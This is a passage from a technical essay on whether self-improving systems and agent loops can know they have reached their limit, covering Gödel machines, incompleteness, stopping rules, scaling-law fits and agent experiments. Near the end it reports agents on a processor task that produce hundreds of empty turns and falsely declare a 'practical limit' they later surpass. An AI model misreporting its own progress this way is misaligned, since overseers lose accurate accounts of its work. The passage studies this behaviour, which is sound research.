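*From Philosophy to Program Size* gives a short proof. It uses a program *P* that searches all the proofs the axioms allow until it finds a proof that some program larger than *P* is elegant. *P* then runs that larger program and returns its output. If the axioms prove only true statements, the search never succeeds, because a success would make *P* smaller than an elegant program with the same output, which is a contradiction. *P* consists of *N* bits of axioms and a fixed routine of *c* bits, so the axioms cannot prove that any program larger than *N*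 + *c* bits is elegant.

The constant *c* is only 419 characters in the tutorial version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, which uses the programming language LISP. A program that generates every theorem of standard mathematics needs only a few kilobytes, while the weights of a large language model take up billions of bytes. If a system shortened a program as large as those weights until it was elegant, no proof from the standard axioms could confirm that it was. The system would keep trying and failing to shorten the program further, and its log would not show that it had finished.

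One extra fact would settle the matter for every program below a given size. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* points out that an axiom of *N* bits could state which program smaller than *N* bits takes longest to halt. A system with that axiom could run all the programs smaller than *N* bits until that one stops. Any program still running would never stop, so the system would have all the outputs and could pick out the smallest program for each. Without the axiom, the system lacks this information and cannot derive it from the axioms it already has. Even with it, the wait could be extremely long, because the longest running time grows faster than any computable function of *N*.

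Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program, so for some tasks there is no limit to reach. In one version of his theorem, any program for a certain function can be replaced by one that, on all but finitely many inputs, takes at most *t* steps where the original takes 2^*t*. The replacement can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. Blum later proved that no general procedure can turn a program into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. If a self-improving system stalled on such a function, a faster program would always exist. However, Blum constructed these functions for the proof, and they have no other use.

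### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber claims that such a rewrite is globally optimal, with "no local maxima". If he is right, a Gödel machine would avoid one of the main reasons that self-improvement loops stall below their limit, but nobody has built a full version.

The machine starts with two programs, an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world and a proof searcher that runs beside it. It also has axioms that describe how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, what resources each action uses, which events bring rewards, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's initial code. Other axioms cover standard mathematics and probability theory. Finally, the machine has a utility function, typically the expected total reward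 over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording something that the machine has observed about its own state, so they can't add an invalid step. The searcher works in rounds and gives more probable techniques more time. A technique with a probability of 1 in 1,024 runs for one step in round 10 and 1,024 steps in round 20. Each technique's time doubles with every round, so the searcher will find any proof that a technique can produce if it runs long enough.

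A technique can also write a candidate rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine runs the rewrite only if it has proved this statement:

utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of continuing with the present software

If the machine can prove that a subroutine could run twice as fast, and that the change takes a negligible part of its lifetime, it has shown which utility is greater without calculating either one.

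Schmidhuber's optimality theorem holds because the machine must prove that rewriting itself now has higher utility than continuing with its present software. Continuing includes searching for other rewrites, so its utility already counts every rewrite that the searcher would find later. If waiting for one of those were at least as good as rewriting now, the claim to be proved would be false, and consistent axioms that describe the machine correctly couldn't prove it.

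With the two-switch agent, a loop that changed one switch at a time got stuck at 60. A Gödel machine would turn on both at once if its axioms allowed it to prove that the pair scores 75. It could even turn on the notebook alone first, temporarily lowering the score by two points, if it could prove that this was the quickest way to the pair.

The theorem defines "globally optimal" by comparing a rewrite only with what the present proof searcher would go on to find. Suppose the machine can prove that some rewrite scores 62, but its searcher would not reach the proof about the rewrite that scores 75 within the machine's lifetime. Waiting is then worth 60, so the machine is right to accept 62. Schmidhuber says that the optimality is relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy.

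### When the machine finds no proof

The theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine has proved useful. If the proof searcher runs for years without finding such a proof, there may be no better version. There may also be a better version whose usefulness the axioms cannot establish, or one with a proof too long for the machine's time and memory. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine would ignore both kinds of improvement. It behaves the same way in all three cases, so its failure to find a proof can't show that it has reached its limit.

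Moser and colleagues show that their model must contain unprovable improvements. Suppose a gate accepts an update only with a proof, and the proofs are sound. A program could list all the pairs of agents that the gate would accept. But no program can list exactly the pairs in which the second agent is better. To include a pair, it would have to establish that the first agent scores 0, and some agents score 0 only because they run forever. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed none or only finitely many, a program could add the missing pairs to its list and so list every improvement, which is impossible.

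In a simple environment, the machine could prove that it had nothing left to gain. Schmidhuber imagines one where the greatest reward comes from repeating one action forever, as quickly as possible. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The proof that justified the deletion would amount to a proof that the machine could not improve any further.

Even with unlimited time, a machine with consistent axioms can never prove that its proof search will fail to justify another rewrite, even if this is true. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including statements that justify a rewrite. A proof that the search will never justify one would therefore also prove that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency.

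Schmidhuber replies that people are no better off. If there is no provably good way of rewriting the initial software, "then humans will not find one either". This is fair if "find" means "prove from the same axioms", but people often adopt improvements without proof. An engineer who tests a new version on a thousand tasks and finds that it does better will usually install it, and later systems inspired by the Gödel machine also test their rewrites instead of proving that they help. Tests can mislead, but they can reveal improvements that a machine restricted to proofs could not adopt.

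People can also adopt new axioms. A Gödel machine may change its axioms only if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful. Schmidhuber's example is adding or substituting theorems that already follow from the old axioms, which can speed up the search but cannot make anything new provable. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) describes systems that build successors with stronger axioms. A successor can settle some questions its predecessor couldn't, but it has undecidable statements of its own. If one of its new axioms is false, a successor could also "prove" that a harmful rewrite is useful.

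A system might stay stalled even when it knows of an improvement. Yampolskiy describes the *procrastination paradox*, in which making a change tomorrow is as good as making it today. A system that reasons this way every day never makes the change. Schmidhuber's condition has this weakness if waiting loses no reward, because it accepts a rewrite only if switching now is better than continuing and switching later. He also offers a relaxed condition that accepts a rewrite if it is at least as good as continuing. In most real settings, waiting loses some reward, which makes switching now better than switching later.

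### Programs that write their successors

Yampolskiy's survey includes a model by Matt Mahoney in which each program writes the next. One program improves on another if it scores higher after some amount of running time and the other never overtakes it afterwards. An *improving sequence* is an endless series of programs, each improving on the one before. Mahoney defines a recursively self-improving program as the first member of an improving sequence in which every program outputs the next, so a program that reached a limit would not qualify. Chen and colleagues warn against defining "recursive" to require endless improvement, since a system can revise itself repeatedly without being able to do so forever.

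Mahoney proved that these programs gain very little information. To reconstruct the millionth program, you need only the first program and the number one million, because you can run the first program to get the second, run the second to get the third, and so on. Writing the number takes 20 bits. The shortest description of a program therefore grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generations. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that a self-improving program could in practice gain only very limited knowledge.

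This conclusion is too strong if "knowledge" means the ability to perform well. The rules of checkers fit on a page and determine perfect play, but Schaeffer's group needed years of computing to work out that the game is a draw. A program that worked out perfect play from the rules would improve enormously while gaining hardly any information in Mahoney's sense. His theorem doesn't explain why such a program might stall halfway.

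Yampolskiy also offers a short argument that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then modifies itself and solves it. Because the program made the modification itself, it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The argument uses "can solve" in two senses. If a program's abilities include everything its successors can do, the argument shows only that a program never leaves its own design space. The limit of that space may still be far above the program's present score.

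Yampolskiy's *RSI Convergence Theory* suggests a possible test for the limit. He conjectures that if intelligence has an upper limit, different self-improving systems will reach it by different routes and, as they shorten their code, end up as the same program. If he is right, two unrelated systems stalling at the same design would be some evidence that they had reached the limit, though they might only have reached the same local optimum. He notes that systems would not converge if several equally short programs tied for the maximum, or if intelligence had no limit. Chaitin's theorem also implies that if the final program were large, the systems couldn't prove that it was the shortest.

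### What remains possible for bounded systems

One could object that these theorems are about worst cases, and that nobody would build a program like *q*. The theorems allow useful gates and continued self-improvement, as Moser and colleagues stress. They show that every gate fails on some candidate, but not that a real proposer will ever suggest that candidate. Schmidhuber similarly notes that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

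A program can be hard to score even without self-reference. For example, a program of a few lines can check the even numbers above 2, one by one, and output 1 if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. Under the example score, it scores 1 exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The program never refers to a gate, but its score is unknown because nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

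Setting a deadline removes the difficulty. Moser and colleagues limit the number of candidates, the steps the proposer can take to produce each one, and the steps each one can run. The searcher tries them all and returns the first one that beats the current agent before the deadline. With 100 candidates, a million steps to produce each one and another million to run it, the whole search takes about 200 million steps. If the searcher returns "none found", none of the candidates that arrived in time was better by this measure. The Goldbach program scores 0 if it hasn't output 1 by the deadline.

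The deadline also stops *q* from working. To do the opposite of what the searcher predicts, *q* has to run the whole search within itself. That takes longer than the time allowed for one candidate, so *q* scores 0. The time limits can vary from one agent to the next, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

This guarantee covers only the score within the deadline, and only for the candidates that the searcher tried, not the other designs that the proposer could have offered. Moser and colleagues also prove that a loop can satisfy it at every step while getting worse. For example, an agent might solve ten tasks but always miss the deadline. Each update could then make it solve one more task on time but lose the ability to solve another.

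| Updates accepted | Solved on time | Solved late | Not solved | Score within the deadline | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts all five updates by the score it measures, and none of them was designed to fool it. If the loop then stalls, its log shows steady progress up to a plateau, but the agent solves half as many tasks as it did at the start. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer deadline, which would reveal the tasks that the agent used to solve late but no longer solves.

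Restricting the design space can sometimes reveal more about the limit than setting a deadline does. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) studied an agent that repairs small logic programs. In the smallest case, one gate combines inputs *a* and *b*, another combines *c* and *d*, and a top gate combines the two results. Each gate is AND, OR or XOR. At first the top gate is fixed as AND and the agent may change only the two lower gates, which gives nine possible programs.

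Suppose the target is "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*)". When *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* and *d* are 0, the target outputs 1. But AND, OR and XOR all output 0 when both inputs are 0, so the gate for *c* and *d* outputs 0 whichever type the agent chooses. The top gate is AND, so it also outputs 0. None of the nine programs can therefore match the target, and an agent that failed to repair the program would have reached a proven limit. The same argument works for larger versions, in which testing every program would take far too long. If the agent could also change the top gate, it could reach the target.

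Lu's experiment also shows the difference between faster search and a higher limit. In a version with eight inputs and all gates open to change, two agents could reach the same 2,187 targets. One tried programs in a fixed order and needed 1,094 checks on average to find the right one. The other remembered the inputs on which earlier programs had failed, skipped any program that got those inputs wrong, and needed about 10. A self-improving system that suddenly solves more problems within its budget may therefore have become better at searching without any change in what it could eventually reach.

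Designers can also give a system a test for when it has finished learning. In Lu (2026), *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, a learner asks a teacher about an unknown rule that looks at the last three binary digits of a number. The rule selects some of those digits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. The third question added nothing, because the answer for 6 was predictable from the answers for 3 and 5. Two rules still fit, one that selects the last two digits and one that selects only the third from last, and they give different outputs for 1. Asking about 1 instead of 6 would have identified the rule, and the learner could have confirmed this because it had a complete description of the possible rules.

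Without such a description, no general procedure can supply the test. Lu proves this even for a learner choosing between only two programs. If the designers guarantee that the programs behave differently, the learner can try inputs until it finds one on which they disagree. Without that guarantee, the programs may behave identically on every input, in which case the search never ends.

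## Estimating the remaining room from past gains

A developer who has neither a proof nor a complete description of the design space can still make estimates from the log. A run of failures puts an upper bound on the loop's success rate, and the sizes of past gains may suggest how much is left to gain. Both estimates rest on assumptions that the developer cannot confirm from the log.

### Thirty failures in a row

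Suppose a loop makes 30 attempts and none beats the current best. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30.

| Success rate | Chance of 30 failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

Thirty failures in a row practically rule out a success rate of 20%, but they would be unsurprising at 1%. At a success rate of 9.5%, the chance of 30 straight failures is 5%, so 9.5% is the 95% upper confidence bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound, here 10%.

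This bound is weak evidence of a limit if the loop can keep running. At a success rate of 5%, another 60 attempts would produce at least one improvement about 95% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000, but no number of failures lowers it to zero.

The bound covers only improvements that the evaluator detects. If the tests miss half of the real improvements, up to about 19% of the proposals could be better than the current version. The bound also covers only the proposer that made the attempts. A loop that changes one switch at a time never proposes turning on both at once, so its success rate from the design that scores 60 is zero whether or not the pair scores 75.

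The calculation also requires independent attempts, which are rare in a self-improvement loop. A language model that reads its own log may spend many attempts on variations of one idea. If 30 attempts consist of ten variations on each of three ideas, and the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the log contains only three independent failures, for which the bound is 63%.

A model's attempts at a problem can share an approach even when it never sees its earlier attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer each of 240 questions 16 times, both before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model's 16 answers used three approaches, while the trained model's 16 answers all used the same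 one. If all of the trained model's answers had failed, they would have been good evidence against that approach but hardly any against the other two.

### Counting the optima that repeated searches find

One way to get independent searches is *multistart*, in which a program picks a random starting design, improves it by small changes until none helps, records this local optimum, and begins again from another random design. If 100 searches find only ten different optima, there are probably few others, but if 20 searches find ten, there are probably many more.

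Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *Bayesian stopping rules for multistart global optimization methods*, turned this intuition into formulas. Each local optimum has a *region of attraction*, the set of starting designs from which the search ends there. A random search therefore finds an optimum with a probability equal to its region's share of the design space. Nobody knows the number of optima or the sizes of their regions in advance, so Boender and Rinnooy Kan start from a neutral belief and update it with the results. The neutral belief treats every number of optima as equally likely and, for a given number, every way of dividing the space among them as equally likely. After *n* searches that found *w* distinct optima, the estimates are:

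expected total number of optima = *w*(*n* − 1) / (*n* − *w* − 2)

expected share of the space that leads to unseen optima = *w*(*w* + 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The unseen share is also the chance that the next search finds a new optimum. The same analysis gives the probability that the searches have already found every optimum.

| Searches | Distinct optima found | Expected total | Expected unseen share | Chance that none is missing |
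|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 23.8 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 11.3 | 1.1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.01% | 90% |

After 100 searches, only about 1% of the space leads to a new optimum, but the odds are still two to one that at least one optimum has not been found, because the region leading to it may be very small. That optimum may also be the best one. If the quality of an optimum is unrelated to the size of its region, the chance that the best optimum has not been found is *w*/(*n* − 1), or about 10%, which is nine times the chance that the next search will find a new optimum.

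The estimate fails if the search cannot start in some parts of the space. Boender and Rinnooy Kan point out that the starting designs can be drawn from any fixed distribution, but the unseen share is then measured under that distribution. Even a large region adds nothing to the unseen share if no search ever starts there.

Suppose the two-switch loop always starts with both switches off. All 100 searches end at the design that scores 60, so *w* is 1. The formulas give 1.02 optima, an unseen share of 0.02%, and a 98% chance that none is missing. But if the notes help, the pair that scores 75 is a better optimum, and every search missed it. If each search instead started from one of the four designs at random, a quarter of them would on average start at that pair and stay there, so the chance that all 100 would miss it is at most about one in three trillion.

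Restarting a coding agent with a new random seed does not spread the starting points in this way, because the agent begins from the same code, prompt and model each time. If its restarts keep producing the same few designs, it would probably reach few others from that starting point.

### Curves with and without a limit

Developers can also extrapolate from the sizes of past gains. Suppose an agent starts at 60 and gains 8, 4, 2 and 1 points in its first four rounds. If each gain keeps being half the one before, the total gain approaches 16 and the limit is 76. If the gain in round *k* is instead 8/*k*, the first four gains are 8, 4, 2.7 and 2. These gains also shrink, but their sum grows without bound.

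| Round | Score if each gain halves | Score if the gain is 8/*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 74 | 74.7 |
| 4 | 75 | 76.7 |
| 10 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| 83 | 76.0 | 100.0 |

After four rounds, the two scores differ by 1.7 points. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score near 75 has a standard error of about two points, so a single run could easily fit either curve. By round ten, the difference is more than seven points, and the developer could tell the curves apart.

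A longer record still cannot establish that there is no limit. Gains of 8/*k*^1.1 approach a total of about 85 points, while gains of 8/*k* add up without limit, yet after ten rounds the first total is only two points below the second. Whether the total has a limit depends on gains beyond the end of any log. If the score is a percentage, the gains must stop following 8/*k* by round 83 at the latest, when the score would pass 100.

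Even a correct curve describes only what happens if the loop continues in the same way. If the developers add a tool or replace the proposer, the gains may follow a different curve with a different limit.

### How stable fitted limits have been

The best-known fitted limit in machine learning comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann's group at DeepMind published in 2022. The group trained more than 400 language models and measured each one's *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts text. It then fitted the formula

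*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches *E*, the *irreducible loss*. The published estimate of *E* was 1.69.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original figures. Fitting the same formula to them gave an estimate of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's group confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

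For a model with a loss of 1.90, the correction reduces the estimated maximum improvement from 0.21 to 0.08. This difference came entirely from the curve fitting, since nobody had trained another model.

The published error bars did not reveal the problem. One quantity in the law determines how much of a larger computing budget should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann's group gave an interval for it only 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recalculates the interval by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the answers vary, and obtains a width of about 0.045. Starting every refit from the finished fit reproduces the narrow interval, because the answers then barely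 move.

Better fitting does not remove all the uncertainty, because a loss curve that falls slowly toward a low floor can look much like one that falls quickly toward a higher floor. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training results by the standard method. They then looked for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. The curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

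Some of that disagreement arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore used branch and bound to find fits provably close to the best possible. On an artificial data set, two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error still disagreed by a factor of 75. They recommend reporting the range of predictions from near-optimal fits instead of a single curve.

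Limits fitted to reinforcement learning have a better record over short distances. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of answers that were correct, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

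Here *R* is the pass rate after an amount of computing *C*, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the amount of computing needed to reach half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if *R*₀ is 0.20, *A* is 0.60, *B* is 1 and *C*mid is 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), the pass rate is 0.40 after 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.56 after 9,000 and 0.596 after 99,000.

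In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued training to 100,000. The curve closely predicted the later results. Three separate runs of the same recipe gave values of the fitted ceiling, *A*, within about 0.02 of one another.

But the ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, *A* rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the experimenters switched the model's final layer to more precise arithmetic. Rounding errors had caused the program that generated answers and the program that learned from them to compute slightly different probabilities, and the extra precision reduced the mismatch. A developer who took 0.52 for the model's limit would have missed a gain of nine percentage points. Larger training batches and longer answer limits also raised the fitted ceiling.

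Early scores may give little evidence of whether a ceiling exists. In a later test, Cheng and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted two curves to the scores from the first 200 training steps: the S-shaped curve and a curve without a limit. In the curve without a limit, each doubling of computing adds the same amount to the score. On average, both curves explained more than 99% of the variation in the scores. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing. The mathematics model stayed closer to the curve without a limit, while the other model levelled off and its average score followed the S-shaped curve.

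Cheng and colleagues also explain why the two curves are hard to tell apart. In their mathematical model, training raises the probability of workable strategies, and improvement has a limit because no probability can exceed 1. Yet over a range of up to 30%, both curves stay within 1% of the true one. A record of past gains can therefore fit the curve without a limit even when a limit exists. Neither curve can represent reinforcement-learning runs that resume improving after a long stall.

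### Counting noise as progress

These extrapolations assume the recorded gains are real, but a loop can record improvements that did not happen. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop for repairing an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. A language model examines the agent's mistakes on 50 questions and proposes a repair, usually an addition to the agent's prompt. If the repair helps on those questions, the loop tests it on 100 others and keeps it unless the score falls.

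Nakajima ran the loop on five different random selections of questions. In four runs, the score on the 100 test questions rose by between 0.05 and 0.10. In the other run, seed 101, the loop accepted six changes and the score went from 0.78 to 0.79. The final agent corrected seven of the original's errors and made six new ones. Nakajima puts the noise in such scores at roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so this run shows no measurable improvement.

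Five of the six changes were prompt edits, with logged gains of 0.01, 0.07, 0.09, 0.00 and 0.01. Nakajima describes each figure as the gain over the previous version. If so, the five gains should add up to a total improvement of 0.18. He attributes the discrepancy to later edits reworking questions that earlier ones had already addressed.

The numbers better fit another explanation, that every figure compares the edited agent with the original. That would explain why the last edit in seed 101 has the same count as the whole run, seven answers fixed and six broken. In the run called seed 5, both counts are also the same, at eleven fixed and one broken. If so, the score in seed 101 reached 0.87 after the third edit and was back at 0.78 after the fourth. Under either explanation, someone counting accepted changes would see six improvements in a run that ended almost where it began.

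The acceptance rule made this easy because it required only that the score not fall. A useless edit that changes ten answers at random fixes at least as many as it breaks 62% of the time, so the rule would accept most such edits. Nakajima suggests requiring a gain of about 0.02 and stopping when successive gains no longer exceed the noise. He expects this would have ended the seed 101 run near its peak, but he has not tested it.

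A stricter rule also rejects small improvements that are real. The only way to reduce both errors is to test on more questions, just as it takes thousands of games to confirm that a chess engine has a 1% edge.

Noise can also create a stall. Suppose a loop tests ten equally good versions and each score has a random error of about three points. The highest scorer will on average appear 4.6 points better than it is. If the loop keeps that score as its record, a later version that is three points better will usually fail to beat it. Retesting the record holder alongside each new candidate removes the advantage of the inflated score.

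### Stopping without knowing

A system has good reason to stop before it reaches its limit if the expected value of another attempt is less than the effort it takes. Boender and Rinnooy Kan apply this idea to multistart. If each new optimum is worth the effort of *c* searches, one of their rules is to continue as long as the chance of finding a new optimum is greater than 1/*c*.

After 100 searches and ten optima, the chance that the next search finds a new optimum is one in 90. Suppose a search costs $10. If a new optimum is worth $500, the next search has an expected value of $5.56 and the program should stop. If a new optimum is worth $2,000, the expected value is $22.22 and it should continue. If it continues and finds nothing new, it should stop after 149 searches in total under this rule. At that point there is still a 52% chance that at least one optimum has not been found.

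A new optimum is usually useful to a self-improving system only if it beats the best one so far. If an optimum's quality is unrelated to the size of its region, an eleventh optimum has a one-in-eleven chance of being the best. The next search then has a one-in-990 chance of finding an improvement, so an improvement would have to be worth at least $9,900 to justify spending $10 on the search.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan tried four stopping rules on seven standard test functions with between two and ten optima. The number of searches had to roughly double for each new optimum. On the function with ten optima, three of the rules stopped too early. The fourth, which applied a fixed penalty if any optimum was missed, ran about twice as long as necessary. They conclude that no rule is best for every purpose, and that users should state how serious missing an optimum would be for them.

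Stopping can be right even when everyone knows better designs exist. Suppose each new design is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and testing one is worthwhile only if the expected gain is at least two points. If the best score so far is *s*, the next design has a (100 − *s*)/100 chance of beating it, by (100 − *s*)/2 points on average. The expected gain is therefore (100 − *s*)²/200 points, which is less than two once *s* is above 80.

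At a score of 70, the expected gain from another test is 4.5 points, so the system should continue. At 80, the expected gain is two points, which only makes up for the resources the test uses. Above 80 the system should stop, even though the limit is 100 and one design in five would score above 80, because the expected gain is worth less than the resources needed to search for one. If each test used a quarter of the resources, the same calculation would justify searching until the score reached 90.

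## Stalls caused by the search for changes

A developer can also investigate a stall by running two copies of the loop from the same starting point, one searching as before and the other searching differently. If the second copy finds clearly better versions, the first had not reached its limit.

### Continuing or forgetting

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a programming-contest problem. A contestant's program receives a grid of dots and repeatedly adds a dot that completes a rectangle with three existing ones. Dots farther from the centre earn more points. An agent running on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash edited the program, and a judge outside the agent's control scored each version on 30 test cases.

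Tan and colleagues used three set-ups: a single agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that could read one another's programs. Each agent made 30 proposals, by which time progress had flattened. They then ran two branches from each stalled state, each with another 30 proposals per agent. In one, the agents kept their conversations and all their earlier programs. In the other, new agents received only the best program so far and its score.

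| Set-up | Gain from continuing | Gain from forgetting | Cost of continuing | Cost of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting cost less because the model has to process the whole conversation again on every turn, and a new conversation is short.

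Both branches had the same model, judge and starting program, and could write the same programs. The agents could therefore have found better programs, but their own history was preventing it. The size of the effect is less certain, because each gain is an average of three repetitions on one task. The team's gains after forgetting had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, which is too much variation to show that a team benefits more than separate agents do.

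Tan and colleagues also compared the set-ups on four tasks, with three runs of each and an equal budget of $20 or $40 per run. The team forgot three times during its run, while the other agents kept their history. The team had the best average on every task. On one task, speeding up a small program for a simulated processor, the single agent cut the program to an average of 1,426 clock cycles, the separate agents to 1,220 and the team to 1,097. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of forgetting from that of communication, so the test from a shared stalled state is better evidence for the effect of forgetting.

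After the first reset, the gains generally became smaller.

| Task | First reset | Second reset | Third reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest 014 | 11.2% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Processor program | 7.0% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Grid puzzle | 3.6% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Training a small language model | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Tan and colleagues think the gains declined because scores were approaching an upper bound, which most of their tasks have. But the gains would also shrink if each new agent, by starting from the best program, inherited the same basic design and had less left to improve in it. On Contest 014, the average score rose by about 104,000, 50,000 and 18,000 points after the three resets. If each later gain were between a third and a half of the one before, the average would level off at around 1.11 or 1.12 million. That level could not be the limit of the task, because one of the three runs had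 already scored 1.145 million. Forgetting had restarted the search, but when scores levelled off again, the developer would still have to ask whether the system had reached its limit or only stopped finding improvements.

### Smaller edits and empty turns

In the logs from Contest 014, history seems to have held the agents back by leading them to make smaller edits. At first, a typical edit changed around 100 lines. By the time the single agent had spent four dollars, its edits changed only a few. The team's edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before its first reset, and its reasoning fell from about 28,000 tokens per proposal to 7,000. In the test from a shared stalled state, the team's first ten proposals per agent changed a median of 40 lines after it forgot its history and six lines when it kept it. The larger edits then began to shrink again.

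On the processor task, the single agents mostly stopped proposing changes. In three runs, 532 of 763 turns produced no new version, and those turns used two-thirds of the money. In all but one of them, the agent read at most one file, edited nothing and declared a plateau. One agent stuck at 1,710 cycles wrote, "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration". It later reached 1,644 cycles, and a team that forgot reached 1,077.

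The agents tested nothing in these empty turns, so the turns provide no evidence about untried versions. A developer who counted them as failed attempts would badly overestimate the evidence for a limit. By the rule of dividing 3 by the number of attempts, 532 failures would put the success rate below about 0.6%.

An agent can also have a promising idea and not try it. During eleven consecutive empty turns, one agent considered a new way of selecting values from a tree. It first rejected the idea because of a mistaken efficiency comparison. It later corrected the mistake and worked out what the idea would require, but still judged the change too complex and risky to attempt.

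A team on the same task got past this kind of obstacle after a reset. Its last few improvements had each saved only a few cycles, bringing the program to 1,201 cycles. A new agent then rewrote how the program read the tree, which slowed it to 1,409 cycles. The agent's second attempt only matched the starting point. It then added a small trick from another agent's program, and the combination reached 1,136 cycles. As with the two switches, the large change helped only when combined with a second one.

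### Separate runs that stall at different scores

Running the same agent several times from the beginning can also show that it has stalled below its limit. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) gave eight runs the same model, puzzle and empty starting point. Their best scores levelled off between 68.3 and 100.0, and large gaps remained after much more computing. The lower-scoring runs had therefore stalled below the limit, but the highest score doesn't show whether the best run had too.

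To see what the runs were exploring, Cai and colleagues showed a language model three programs at a time and asked which of two was more similar in approach to the third. They used the answers to draw a map that places similar programs close together. The map agreed with 85% of the comparisons that were not used to draw it, where guessing would get 50%. Each run's programs mostly stayed in one region, which Cai and colleagues call an *idea basin*. The agents periodically replaced their long conversations with summaries, but this was not enough to get them out of the basin.

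Their remedy, fork-and-flush, starts four agents from scratch and continues with the one that scores highest. After one-third of the budget is used, and again after two-thirds, four new agents copy the leader's files but start with empty conversations, and the best of them becomes the new leader. Each of the twelve agents gets about 6% of the budget, so the three rounds use roughly 72%. Only one agent per round contributes to the final result, so the work behind that result gets less than half the budget of an ordinary single run.

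On 13 tasks, with scores rescaled to a common range, single runs averaged 0.47, the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54, and fork-and-flush averaged 0.78. On Contest 014, the best single run in the comparison scored 39.35 on Cai and colleagues' scale, while fork-and-flush averaged 57.46 and once reached 105.57. One exception was a code-breaking task where single runs did best, averaging 155.3 against 144.6, so one long uninterrupted run is sometimes a better use of the budget.

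Cai and colleagues tested the two parts of the remedy separately on 11 of the tasks. Single runs averaged 0.45. Clearing the conversation without branching raised the average to 0.55, branching without clearing raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. An old conversation was therefore only part of the problem. Even agents with empty conversations often stay in the same region. In one run on a shape-packing task, three of the four new agents barely moved on the map, while the fourth jumped to another region and produced the improvement.

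Tan and colleagues deleted the old files as well as the conversation, whereas fork-and-flush keeps the files. Both methods worked, but nobody has compared them directly. Because the experiments used different models and budgets, they don't show whether old files help a new agent or hold it back.
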